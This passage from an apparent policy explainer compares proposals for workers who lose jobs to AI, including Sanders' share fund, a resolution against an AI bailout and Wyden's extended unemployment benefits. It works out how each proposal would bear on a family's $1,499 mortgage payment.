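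Other plans follow the same pattern. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund of AI company shares that would pay every American $1,000 a year (Fortune, 2026), about two-thirds of one mortgage payment in the example. *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (Congressional Progressive Caucus, 2026) describes a resolution against bailing out AI companies that calls for federal jobs, stronger unemployment insurance and housing assistance. The housing assistance might help people pay a mortgage, depending on what Congress included.

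Senator Ron Wyden's bill would do more for borrowers than most of these, though its main provisions don't mention their debts. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the usual limit of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If 8 million more people became unemployed, the rate would rise from 4.0 percent to about 8.7 percent, just enough to trigger the longer benefits. With 7 million, it would reach only 8.1 percent, and a family that lost its wage would get 26 weeks of benefits, after which it would have nothing to put toward the $1,499.
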